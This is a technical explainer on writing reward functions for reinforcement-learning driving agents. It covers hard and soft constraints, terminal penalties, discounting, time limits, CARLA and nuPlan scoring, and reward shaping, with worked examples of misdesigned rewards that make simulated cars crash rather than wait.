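# Specifying hard and soft constraints in reward functions for autonomous driving

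## What a driving reward function is and what hard and soft mean in it

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. In autonomous driving the agent controls a car, usually a simulated one, and the reward function is the formula that calculates the reward from what happened on the road in the last fraction of a second. Engineers usually write this formula by hand. An outcome they leave out has no effect on the reward, even if it matters to passengers.

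Driving reward functions mostly contain two kinds of requirement, usually called hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints cover events that should never happen, above all collisions, and the drive ends if one does. Soft constraints cover matters of degree, such as how close the car stays to the middle of its lane or how far it exceeds the speed limit, and the car loses a little reward for as long as it falls short. The terms come from mathematical optimisation, where no acceptable solution may break a hard constraint, but "hard" has a weaker meaning in a reward function.

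### States, actions and returns

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) reported what they call the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. Their set-up is small enough to show all the parts. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, had to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road.

The state is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. On the Twizy, this was one forward-facing camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle. The action was a steering angle and a target speed. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Here it was a small neural network, which training adjusts. The step reward was the car's forward speed. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ended when the safety driver, a human on board, took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h.

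Speed added up over time is distance, so the agent was roughly maximising how far it drove before a human had to intervene. After 11 training episodes, about 15 minutes, the best version covered the whole 250 metres without an intervention. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed an intervention about every 23 metres.

The total that training maximises is the return, and it usually gives later rewards less weight:

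G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which trained driving agents in simulation at ten decisions a second, used 0.99. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 37% of its value with a factor of 0.99 (0.99¹⁰⁰), but less than 0.01% with a factor of 0.9. The choice affects safety because much of what the car loses in a crash is reward it would have earned later.

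Roads are unpredictable, so the same policy gets different returns on different drives. Training aims to maximize the average return, so a 1% chance of losing 200 points counts the same as a certain loss of 2 points.

### When a drive ends and when time runs out

An episode can stop because something happened on the road or because a clock in the training software ran out. Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulators, labels the first "terminated" and the second "truncated". The difference changes what the agent learns. Most algorithms do not wait for the end of a drive before they learn from it. They keep an estimate of how much return each state still has to offer, and they correct it after every step with a sum like this:

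value of an action = step reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

When a collision ends the drive, the agent can earn no more reward, so the second part of the sum, the estimate of future reward, is zero. When a time limit ends it, the car could have kept driving, so the estimate stays in the sum. Software that sets the estimate to zero in both cases teaches the agent that a car cruising safely at the time limit has no future reward. This mistake used to be common. According to Farama's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on a popular algorithm got this right in July 2022. The experiments in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follow what is now standard practice, dropping the estimate at true terminal states and keeping it at time limits.

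Kendall and colleagues also had to end some episodes because other drivers wanted to use the road. They discarded those episodes and restored the network to its earlier state, because the interruptions had nothing to do with how well the car was driving.

When a time limit is part of the task, it changes how much risk is worth taking. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) presents a toy problem in which a car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking does so with probability 80%, but carries a 10% chance of a collision with oncoming traffic, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

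The car should never overtake if it has unlimited time and no discounting, because staying in the queue will eventually get it there. It should always overtake when it has one slot to go and one move left, because overtaking has an 80% chance of gaining the slot, compared with 50% for waiting. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt their risk-taking to it, while those without it could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position in the queue.

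### Hard, soft and enforced constraints

In a reward function, a hard constraint is a requirement whose violation ends the episode, usually with a penalty. A soft constraint is one the car should normally meet, and violating it lowers the reward for as long as the violation lasts, but the episode continues. Jaeger and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their soft constraints include the speed limit, which the agent "may violate in order to avoid a hard penalty like a collision".

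When the car breaks a hard constraint, it receives a terminal penalty, which is a one-off negative reward, and forfeits the reward it would have earned had the drive continued. In *CaRL*, a collision carries a terminal penalty of 1 point and a complete route is worth 100, so early in a drive nearly all of the loss is forfeited reward. The total loss is in the same units as the rewards for speed and lane position, so a collision can be traded off against them and is not strictly forbidden. The loss may be very large, but if every alternative lowers the return more, the policy with the highest return is one that crashes.

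This can happen in simple situations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle and whose reward function penalizes lack of progress. If the car waits long enough, these penalties add up to more than the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle gives a higher total reward. The reward function in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, subtracts 200 points for a collision and 0.1 for every time step. Without discounting, a car that stands still for 2,000 steps loses as many points as the collision term would subtract.

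Jaeger and colleagues argue that ending the drive after a violation always leaves the car worse off, because it can earn no further reward. This holds when the car can reach its destination without a violation and earns reward along the way. The deterrent is weaker in the last few metres, when little reward remains to lose. If the car expects negative reward on every remaining step, it gains by ending the drive early unless the terminal penalty outweighs the losses it avoids.

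An enforced constraint, by contrast, is upheld by a mechanism outside the reward, so the policy cannot violate it for any amount of reward. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules added as a layer on top of the car's planning software. The layer calculates the worst-case time to collision, roughly the seconds left before two road users would touch, and keeps the car out of critical situations. It is meant to stop the car from making a dangerous swerve, however highly the policy rates that swerve.

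The safety driver on the Twizy enforced the constraint by taking the controls, which kept the car from straying further. Taking the controls also ended the episode and cut off the reward, which gave the agent a hard constraint to learn from.

### CARLA and nuPlan

Few research groups can afford to train on real roads, so most of this work is done in simulators. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator that models towns in 3D, with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather, and records collisions and other infractions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use it.

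CARLA's main measure, the driving score, is the percentage of the route the car completes multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. Jaeger and colleagues take 0.65 as the median factor for one infraction. With that factor, a completed route scores 65 with one infraction and 42 with two. Their test set, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged dangerous situations.

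nuPlan starts from recordings of real traffic. It runs scenes of 15 seconds in a plain two-dimensional view, and the other vehicles either repeat what they did in the recording or react to the agent. Its closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and has a hard and a soft part of its own. The soft part is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, in the proportions 5:5:4:2. The hard part multiplies that average, and a collision that is the car's fault brings the whole score to zero. So a drive that is perfect except for a comfort score of zero gets 14/16 of the points, or 87.5, and a drive that is perfect except for such a collision gets nothing. Exact replays of the human drivers' own paths score about 96 in traffic that repeats the recording, which makes 100 an unrealistic target.

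The 15-second limit led to aggressive driving in nuPlan. Jaeger and colleagues found that their agents went for quick progress with less regard for collisions, since a car that had already finished its route had no reward left to lose. They added a constant reward for every step the car survived, which made up 60 of the 100 points available.

### From one reward to many terms and back

In 2017, before the Twizy experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a weighted sum of five reward terms. The sum rewarded speed and distance travelled towards the goal, and penalised collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane. Kendall and colleagues preferred a single term, arguing that a hand-written reward for lane position is limited by the intuition behind it.

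They acknowledged that an agent rewarded for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain, and that the reward took no account of where the car was supposed to go. They also noted that the training signal weakened as the car improved, because interventions became rare.

Several groups reported that simple rewards gave too little guidance in traffic, and they switched to denser ones. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) scored the car at each step on how close it was to a desired speed, position and heading, with a reward of −1 when it broke one of the conditions that ended the episode. Jaeger and colleagues describe this general design as dominant among the leading CARLA agents that followed. The 2020 function with the 200-point collision term has seven terms.

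In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 contained reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning without measuring an outcome anyone wants for itself. Their examples include rewards for staying near the lane centre and penalties for changing lanes. They object that such hints are often wrong. A good driver would change lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, but a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from doing so.

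In 2025 Jaeger and colleagues returned to a reward close to the Twizy's. Their car earns points only for completing its route. Major infractions end the drive, and lesser ones reduce the points earned at that moment by a scaling factor. The car outscored earlier reinforcement learning agents with more elaborate rewards in CARLA. A simple reward can still fail, though. They point to an earlier design that penalized collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is to stay parked.

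### A stopped truck

In this example, a hard constraint conflicts with a soft one. A car is 100 seconds from its destination and chooses an action every second. It earns 1 point for each second it spends in its lane at the desired speed, so an undisturbed drive earns 100 points. A stationary truck blocks its lane, and the next lane is empty. If the car crosses the line to go around the truck, it spends 4 seconds outside its lane and earns 4 fewer points. If it hits the truck, it loses C points and the drive ends.

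Keeping to the lane is the soft constraint and avoiding the collision is the hard one. The designer chooses the size of the terminal penalty, C. The car can also stop behind the truck, which keeps it in its lane and avoids a collision, but it earns no points while it waits. There is no discounting, so a point earned in the hundredth second counts as much as one earned in the first.

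## Choosing which events end the drive and what they cost

In the truck example, a collision ended the drive and crossing the lane line did not. A full reward function has to cover many more events, and published designs differ on whether some of them should end the drive.

### Sorting the events

In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues end the drive after any of six events:

- the car collides with any object
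- it leaves the drivable area
- it enters a junction on a red light
- it crosses a stop sign without first coming to a halt
- it strays more than 30 metres from its route
- it goes more than 90 seconds without exceeding 0.1 m/s

Collisions and running a red light carry a terminal penalty of 1 point. The other four events that end the drive carry no penalty, so the car loses only the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. Driving in an oncoming lane violates a soft constraint. The car earns no reward while it is there, but it can return to its own lane and continue.

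In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), fewer events end the drive. Apart from reaching the goal, only a collision or leaving the road does so. Speeding or running a red light subtracts 1 point from the reward for each step it lasts, but the drive continues.

Whether an event should end the drive depends partly on whether its harm can be undone. A car can correct speeding by slowing down, but it cannot undo a collision. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues make a similar distinction for a simulated four-legged robot on the Moon in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026). Their hard constraints cover events that are never acceptable, such as a fall, while soft constraints cover preferences that the robot may briefly override if necessary, such as a limit on walking speed.

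The choice also depends on whether breaking the rule could ever be right. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, the junction is clear and a lorry is about to hit it from behind. A good driver would roll forward. Under the reward of Jaeger and colleagues, running the light and being hit each end the drive and subtract 1 point, so the agent has almost nothing to gain by moving. Under the 2025 reward, it would lose a point per step for the red light and then continue. The drawback is that the agent will also run a red light whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so.

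Simulators can also count collisions against the agent that it did not cause. CARLA penalizes the agent for a rear-end collision even when the other car ran a red light, and Jaeger and colleagues list such crashes as one of their agent's two main failures. In nuPlan, replayed vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, so they can drive into a stationary car. The team therefore ignored nuPlan collisions in training if the agent's car was moving at less than 0.05 m/s. This avoids penalizing the agent for crashes it could not have prevented, but it also removes the penalty when the agent causes a crash by stopping abruptly in front of another car.

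The software also has to detect the event reliably. Jaeger and colleagues dropped red lights and stop signs from their list of events that end a nuPlan drive, partly because nuPlan's score ignores them. The recordings also regularly show human drivers crossing them, sometimes because of labelling errors and sometimes because people drive that way. Keeping these events on the list would have ended some faultless drives.

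A badly chosen threshold can spoil a sensible rule. For Roach, an earlier CARLA agent, the drive ended once the car was 3.5 metres, about a lane's width, from the route planner's chosen lane. The agent therefore could not choose its lane to suit the traffic, and could not have gone around a stopped truck. Where the planned route changed lanes and another vehicle was in the way, the car had to stop and wait, even on a highway. Often it failed to stop and crashed. The newer design's 30-metre limit is meant to catch wrong turns at junctions.

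When the car can only choose between two terminal events, the penalties determine which one the agent prefers. Jaeger and colleagues subtract 1 point for a collision and nothing for leaving the road, so a car that must do one or the other does better by leaving the road. The drive ends at that moment, so anything the car would have hit beside the road doesn't affect the return.

The 2025 design of Abouelazm and colleagues instead penalizes leaving the road at least as heavily as a collision. The agent loses 1 point for leaving the road and 0.5 to 1 point for a collision, depending on speed, with the same weight applied to both. At half the car's top speed, the collision penalty is 0.75, so the agent scores better by hitting the obstacle than by steering onto the verge.

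### Ending the drive only if a violation lasts or gets worse

Some designs give the car time to correct a violation. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained camera-based agents in CARLA. A collision ended the drive at once, but other violations ended it only if the car stayed off the road for 1 second, in the wrong lane for 3 seconds, or below 1 km/h for 10 seconds.

The car also lost 20 points for every step it spent off the road or in the wrong lane, at 20 steps a second. It therefore lost about 400 points for one second off the road. Staying in the wrong lane until the three-second limit lost it about 1,200 points, more than twice the 500-point collision penalty, although the wrong lane was nominally the more lenient category.

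The length of the allowance determines which manoeuvres are possible. The car in the truck example needs 4 seconds outside its lane. If the simulator classes the next lane as a wrong lane, a 3-second limit ends the drive partway around the truck. The limit applies only to continuous violations, so a car could reset the timer by briefly returning to its lane, although the loss of 20 points per step discourages this.

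Another approach is to end the drive with a probability that grows with the severity of the violation. The lunar robot was trained with a method of this kind, called Constraints as Terminations. At every step, the software calculates a termination probability δ (delta) for each constraint:

δ = p × min(size of violation ÷ largest typical violation, 1)

The size of the violation is how far a quantity exceeds its limit. The largest typical violation is a running estimate from training, and p is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. If the robot breaks several constraints at once, only the largest δ counts.

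Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set p, the maximum chance of losing all later reward, to 100% for hard constraints and 25% for soft ones. A soft violation half as large as the largest typical one therefore gives a 12.5% chance of losing that reward. After ten steps of such violations, the robot's chance of still earning reward is 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. They started p for soft constraints at 5% and raised it gradually over the first 60% of training, because strict limits early on can make a policy too cautious.

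The software does not need to toss a coin and stop the simulation. It can reduce the value of the action by the same proportion:

value of an action = (1 − δ) × (step reward + γ × estimated value of the next state)

This is the ordinary sum when δ is zero, and at 100% the agent gets nothing, as it would if the drive had ended. At values in between, the episode can continue and the agent can learn how to recover.

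In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) used the method for a simulated spacecraft that catches tumbling debris and found a weakness. Each constraint has a single scale, set by the largest violations anywhere in the task. If large violations are common during the approach, a small one during the capture has little effect, even though precision matters most then. The team solved this by splitting such constraints into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact. A single limit on closing speed for both motorways and car parks could have the same problem.

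Probabilistic termination does not eliminate soft violations. The agent will still commit one if it earns enough reward to outweigh the small chance of losing future reward, and the lunar team expected some violations to remain. Their robot spent as little as a tenth of the time violating soft constraints that a robot trained without constraints did, and it broke no hard constraints. These results come from simulated robots and may not hold for driving.

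### The penalty and the forfeited reward

Written as a sum, the agent's loss from a terminal event is

loss = terminal penalty + reward the rest of the drive would have brought

The CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues gives 100 points for a full route. Assuming the car would have driven the rest of the route perfectly, a crash with 60% left loses it 61 points: the 60 it would have earned plus a fixed penalty of 1. A crash with 1% left loses it 2 points, so the deterrent is about 30 times stronger in the first case even though the designer set the same penalty for both.

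Discounting narrows this gap. The agent averaged 16.4 km/h in tests. On a one-kilometre route, at ten steps a second, that speed earns about 0.046 points per step. A long stream of equal rewards has a discounted value of

step reward ÷ (1 − γ)

which here, with a discount factor of 0.99, is 0.046 ÷ 0.01, or about 4.6 points. With 60% of the route left, the discounted loss from a crash is therefore about 5.6 points, including the penalty. With 1% left it is about 1.9. The forfeited reward stays almost constant for most of the route and falls away in roughly the last 30 seconds. By the final metres, the terminal penalty makes up about half of the total loss.

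In nuPlan's 15-second scenes, the survival bonus keeps some reward at stake after the car has finished its route. It changes the step reward to

new reward = (1 − s) × old reward + s × 100 ÷ N

where s is the share of the points paid for survival and N is the number of steps in the scene. Jaeger and colleagues chose s = 0.6, and N is 150, so the car earns 0.4 points for each step it survives. If it finishes its route after 10 seconds, it still has 50 steps to go, worth 20 points. A crash at that moment costs about 20 points instead of 1.

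A car that stands still for the whole scene also receives 60 points. This does less harm in nuPlan because the car cannot make the scene longer and starts at the speed of the recorded human driver. On a drive with no fixed length, a constant reward for every step would encourage the car to prolong the drive.

### Negative step rewards

Forfeiting the reward from the rest of the drive deters a crash only if that reward would have been positive. Suppose the lane next to the stopped truck is also blocked, and the designer subtracts half a point for every second the car stands still. If the drive has 100 seconds left, the agent loses 50 points by waiting. If it crashes into the truck, it loses C points, but the drive ends and it loses nothing more. When C is 30, the agent therefore scores higher by crashing.

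If each of those 100 seconds added half a point instead, the same crash would lower the total reward by 80 points, 30 from the penalty and 50 from forfeited reward. The two cases differ only in the sign of the step reward.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found a related problem in the lunar robot's training. Multiplying the reward by 1 − δ shrinks its negative terms as well as its positive ones. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for its task and loses 0.4 for using power. If it breaks a constraint and δ is 25%, the power penalty shrinks to 0.3, and if δ is 100%, the penalty disappears. With δ at 25%, breaking the constraint still lowers the robot's total from 0.6 to 0.45. But if the power penalty were 1.6, breaking the constraint would raise the total from −0.6 to −0.45.

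Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore made every reward term zero or positive. Instead of subtracting the power used, they added a term of the form exp(−power ÷ μ), where the constant μ sets the scale. The term equals 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards zero as it uses more. This still rewards saving power, and a violation can only reduce the robot's total reward. A driving designer can do the same by rewarding closeness to the lane centre instead of penalising distance from it.

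Positive step rewards may also lead an agent to put off arriving, because arriving ends the drive and the agent stops earning points. A large reward for reaching the goal counters this. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained an agent on progressively longer routes in CARLA and scaled the goal reward with both the length of the route and the stage of training. On a 150-metre route in the final stage, their formula gives 1,560 points. Jaeger and colleagues avoid the problem in CARLA by rewarding distance along the route, up to a total of 100 points, so taking longer earns nothing extra.

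### Waiting behind an obstacle

The best-known result of negative step rewards is a blocked car that rams an obstacle instead of waiting. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues credit the example to Knox and colleagues. They open their 2025 paper with it and blame the safety term, because penalizing only the collision itself gives the agent no signal about the risky approach. They think changing the weights may reduce the problem but does not fully solve it, and they propose a graded penalty for danger.

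Such a penalty lowers the reward for the approach, but the total penalty for a long enough wait can still exceed any fixed penalty for danger and collision combined, unless discounting limits that total.

Khanzada and Kwon's reward shows how quickly this can happen. A stationary car loses about 7 points per step: 5 because it is 5 m/s short of its target speed, and 2 because it is below 1 km/h. At 20 steps a second, it loses more than the 500-point collision penalty in under four seconds, and about 1,400 points by the time the 10-second limit ends the drive. Their simulations had no other traffic, so the car rarely had a good reason to wait. In traffic, a car with the same reward could lose fewer points by crashing than by waiting in a short queue.

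Discounting sometimes removes the incentive to crash rather than wait, because it limits the total penalty for waiting. The 2020 reward function with the 200-point collision term subtracts 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless wait subtracts at most 0.1 ÷ 0.01, or 10 points, far less than the collision penalty. The same factor would not fix the reward of Khanzada and Kwon, where ten seconds at a standstill would still subtract about 600 points.

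A more dependable solution is to reward progress and subtract nothing for time. Under the CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a blocked car gets no reward while it waits, and if the obstacle never moves, the drive ends after 90 seconds with no penalty. Ramming the obstacle loses the car 1 point, so waiting is better, and much better if the road might clear.

Saleem and Kim kept a penalty for idling but waived it within 20 metres of a red light. Elsewhere, the penalty begins once the car has stayed below 0.6 m/s for between 1.25 and 1.75 seconds, depending on the stage of training, and reaches its maximum 4 seconds later. It still applies to a car stuck behind a stopped truck or in a traffic jam. With this approach, the designer has to anticipate every good reason for standing still.

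### Running out of time

A penalty for running out of time can also discourage necessary waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) therefore give no penalty when the car reaches the step limit, using the example of a car that has to let others pass at a junction. The software must also keep the estimate of future reward at the limit, because otherwise the waiting car still loses that reward.

Saleem and Kim use a separate terminal reward for reaching the time limit, but none for getting stuck, because the idling penalty has already been accumulating. At each step, their agent receives 99 numbers describing the car, the route, the traffic lights and nearby obstacles. Pardo and colleagues' agents learned to adjust their behavior as the time limit approached, but Saleem and Kim's agent cannot do this because its inputs don't include the time remaining.

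Jaeger and colleagues give the time left before the limit and before the 90-second rule applies only to the network that estimates future reward during training, not to the network that drives the car. The estimate can then account for the deadline without encouraging the car to hurry. In their comparison, adding these and a few similar inputs made little difference. The driving score went from 42 to 41 and route completion from 93% to 94%.

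The same team handled stationary cars in two ways. In their own design, 90 seconds at a standstill is a terminal event, so the agent learns that a stuck car has no future reward. This suits a car that has got itself stuck. In their rebuilt version of Think2Drive, another CARLA agent, whose code is not public, about 100 seconds at a standstill counts as a time-out and the return still includes the estimated future reward, which suits a car in a jam that will eventually clear.

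### Flat penalties and penalties that rise with speed

The simplest collision penalty is a fixed number. Abouelazm and colleagues object in their 2024 review that it treats a minor bump at low speed like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Several designs avoid this by making the penalty depend on v, the car's speed at impact. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, used the square of the speed for a simulated car with a top speed of 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) in dense, unregulated traffic. The table compares four formulas up to that speed, with v in metres per second.

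| Design | Points lost | At 0 m/s | At 3 m/s | At 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanzada and Kwon | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025, before weighting | 0.5 + 0.5 × v ÷ top speed | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Think2Drive, as rebuilt by Jaeger and colleagues | 1 + v | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Cai and Hsu | 1000 × (v² + 0.5) | 500 | 9,500 | 36,500 |

The designs use different units, so only the growth along each row is comparable. From a standstill to 6 m/s, the penalty doubles in the second row and rises sevenfold in the third and 73-fold in the last. A squared speed term is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, which quadruples when the speed doubles.

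The speed term matters most when the car can no longer avoid a collision. The agent then forfeits the remaining reward and incurs any flat penalty regardless of its speed, so neither gives it much reason to brake in the last second before impact. Even a modest speed term gives it a reason, because the penalty shrinks as the car slows.

The steep formula made learning harder for Cai and Hsu. Their planner relies on a neural network that predicts future reward, and the predictions had to change sharply near a possible collision. They split the prediction into two parts, one for collisions and one for everything else, and trained the network to estimate each separately.

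All three speed-based formulas use the agent's own speed, so a car that stops in the path of a fast lorry receives the minimum penalty, however violent the crash. The formulas also do not account for who gets hurt, although a slow collision with a pedestrian can be worse than a faster one with a barrier. The 2024 review describes designs that set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, and others that use the damage the simulator calculates. Abouelazm and colleagues note that damage is extremely difficult to calculate for real collisions.

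Scaling the collision penalty by speed also penalizes the slowest collisions least, and a car stuck behind an obstacle can choose to hit it slowly. Cai and Hsu subtract 4 points per step from a stationary car. A very slow collision loses little more than 500 points, about the same as standing still for 125 steps without discounting. Almost all of that penalty comes from the constant 0.5 in their formula, and without it a slow enough collision would carry almost no penalty.

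## Writing graded terms for lane position, speed and danger

Once a car can drive reasonably well, most steps involve no terminal event, and their reward comes from graded terms. These vary with how far the car is from the lane centre, the desired speed or a safe distance. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 CARLA papers and list roughly 60 with a speed term, nearly 40 with a lane-deviation term and only two with a penalty for a short time to collision.

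### Lane position

In the CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a car that is off-centre earns fewer points for its progress. The software multiplies those points by a factor that falls in a straight line from 1 on the centreline to 0 on the lane marking:

lane factor = 1 − d ÷ h

Here d is the car's distance from the centreline and h is half the width of the lane. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, h is 1.75 metres, so a car half a metre off-centre has a factor of 0.71 and loses 29% of its points. The factor does not apply inside junctions.

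Other designs subtract a penalty instead. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one proportional to the car's offset divided by the full lane width. The lane-keeping reward in *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) is 1 minus the offset divided by a constant, with both measured in pixels. All of these are linear, so each extra centimetre of offset lowers the reward by the same amount.

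The lane-position term also depends on which centreline the software measures from. Jaeger and colleagues use the nearest one. When a car goes around a stopped truck, its factor is 0 as it crosses the lane marking and returns to 1 in the middle of the next lane, if that lane runs in the same direction. Their rebuilt version of Think2Drive measures from the planned route and subtracts 2 × distance ÷ 8 at every step. A car one lane over loses 0.875 points per step until it returns, or up to 35 points in four seconds at ten decisions a second.

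For nuPlan, the factor stays at 1 within half a metre of the centreline and then falls to 0 at the marking. The team added this flat zone because the middle of the lane is sometimes the wrong place to drive, for example on a street with parked cars. With the CARLA version, a car would lose 29% of its points for giving parked cars an extra half metre of room.

The shape of the term determines how readily the car makes such adjustments. Suppose moving away from the parked cars is worth 0.2 points per metre, perhaps because it lowers the risk of hitting an opening door. The table shows where the car would settle in a 3.5-metre lane under four penalties, each of which reaches 1 point at or before the lane marking.

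| Shape | Points lost | At 0.5 m | At 1 m | Where the car settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d ÷ 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.57 | on the centreline |
| Quadratic | (d ÷ 1.75)² | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.31 m from it |
| Flat zone, then linear | (d − 0.5) ÷ 1.25 beyond 0.5 m | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 m from it |
| Threshold | 1 if a wheel touches the marking | 0 | 1 | just under 0.85 m from it |

The threshold row assumes a car 1.8 metres wide, which touches the marking when it is 0.85 metres off-centre. Under the linear penalty the car stays in the centre, because each metre off-centre loses 0.57 points and gains only 0.2. The quadratic penalty is almost zero for small deviations, so the car moves some distance off-centre. The threshold penalty gives the car no reason to keep any margin from the marking, and during training the agent gets no warning until a wheel is on the line.

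### Speed

A speed term can penalize any deviation from a desired speed, or it can penalize speeding alone. The 2025 design of Abouelazm and colleagues does the first, with a penalty proportional to

|speed − desired speed| ÷ desired speed

The desired speed is 4 m/s, about 14 km/h. A car driving at 2 m/s or 6 m/s gets a value of 0.5. A car standing still gets 1, even if it has stopped to let someone pass.

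Jaeger and colleagues penalize only speeding. They multiply the reward for progress by a factor that is 1 at or below the speed limit and falls linearly to 0 at 8 km/h above it. At 5 km/h over the limit, the car earns 37.5% of the usual reward for its progress. On an ordinary road, speeding never increases the reward per second. At 51 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, for example, the car covers 2% more ground per second, but the factor drops to 0.875, so it earns about 11% less.

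This factor does not penalize a slow car, which collects the same points for its route, only later. Jaeger and colleagues left out any reward for arriving sooner because the discount factor already makes later points worth less. A desired-speed term, by contrast, requires the designer to know the right speed for every situation.

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues criticize designs that take a fixed desired speed from the speed limit and ignore traffic and weather. They suggest calculating it from the conditions, although they expect this to be difficult on real roads. Think2Drive, as rebuilt by Jaeger and colleagues, does a version of this in simulation. Its target is 80% of the speed limit, reduced as the car approaches a red light, a stop sign or another vehicle. For a vehicle ahead, the formula is

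target speed = 0.8 × speed limit × (distance − 8) ÷ 12.5

with the last fraction kept between 0 and 1. In a 50 km/h zone, a car 13 metres behind another vehicle has a target of 16 km/h. At 8 metres or less the target is zero, so a car waiting behind a stopped truck gets the full speed reward.

This removes the incentive to ram the truck but also weakens the incentive to go around it. Roach, which was trained with the same general type of reward, sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

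Squaring the deviation makes large shortfalls very expensive. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a simulated motorway car that chose an action once a second. It lost

0.5 × (speed − desired speed)²

points each time. At 2 m/s below the desired speed, the car loses 2 points. At 7 m/s below it, which could happen behind a slow lorry, the car loses 24.5 points every second, more than the 20 points that the reward subtracts for a collision. Makantasis and colleagues found their weights by trial and error. They warn that too small a weight on speed produces a car that crawls or refuses to move. They kept the penalty for changing lanes at 0.01 points so that the car would still overtake.

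A threshold is the bluntest option. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) subtract one point per step for speeding, however far the car is over the limit. Under this rule, a speeding car gains nothing by slowing down unless it slows enough to comply.

### The objection that these terms prescribe how to drive

Passengers want to arrive safely and without a long delay, and few care about the centreline for its own sake. Knox and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward should "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", as the standard textbooks on AI and reinforcement learning also advise. Most of the lane and speed terms above do not follow this advice. Knox and colleagues found shaping that goes against it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, and arguably in another two.

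They looked closely at eight of the 13. None separated the shaping from the reward for the outcomes the designers wanted, and none discussed whether the shaping changed which policy was best. Only one, by Jaritz and colleagues, discussed a harmful effect. They trained an agent for a racing game with a reward for staying in the centre of the track, and acknowledged that it stayed there instead of driving the best line.

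Knox and colleagues think this kind of damage is easy to miss. Shaping often makes an agent learn faster, which looks like success, while lowering the best performance the agent can eventually reach. A car that accepts a higher risk of a crash to stay centred gives up safety for something nobody asked for, whereas a car that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash is trading one real goal for a more important one.

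Jaeger and colleagues object to rewards for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules calculate these desired values, so the agent learns to copy the rules, including their mistakes. If the rules specify a poor lane, an agent that chooses a better one gets a lower reward.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) accepts much of this criticism. It notes that a reward for staying near the centreline helps a car quickly learn to keep to the road, but can leave it following slow traffic indefinitely when combined with safety rewards. It still says shaping works in practice and recommends keeping it, with careful checks for side effects, until a better method appears.

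### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a way to give hints without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add any reward of this form:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential, Φ (phi), is a number the designer assigns to each state based on how promising it looks. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a worse one.

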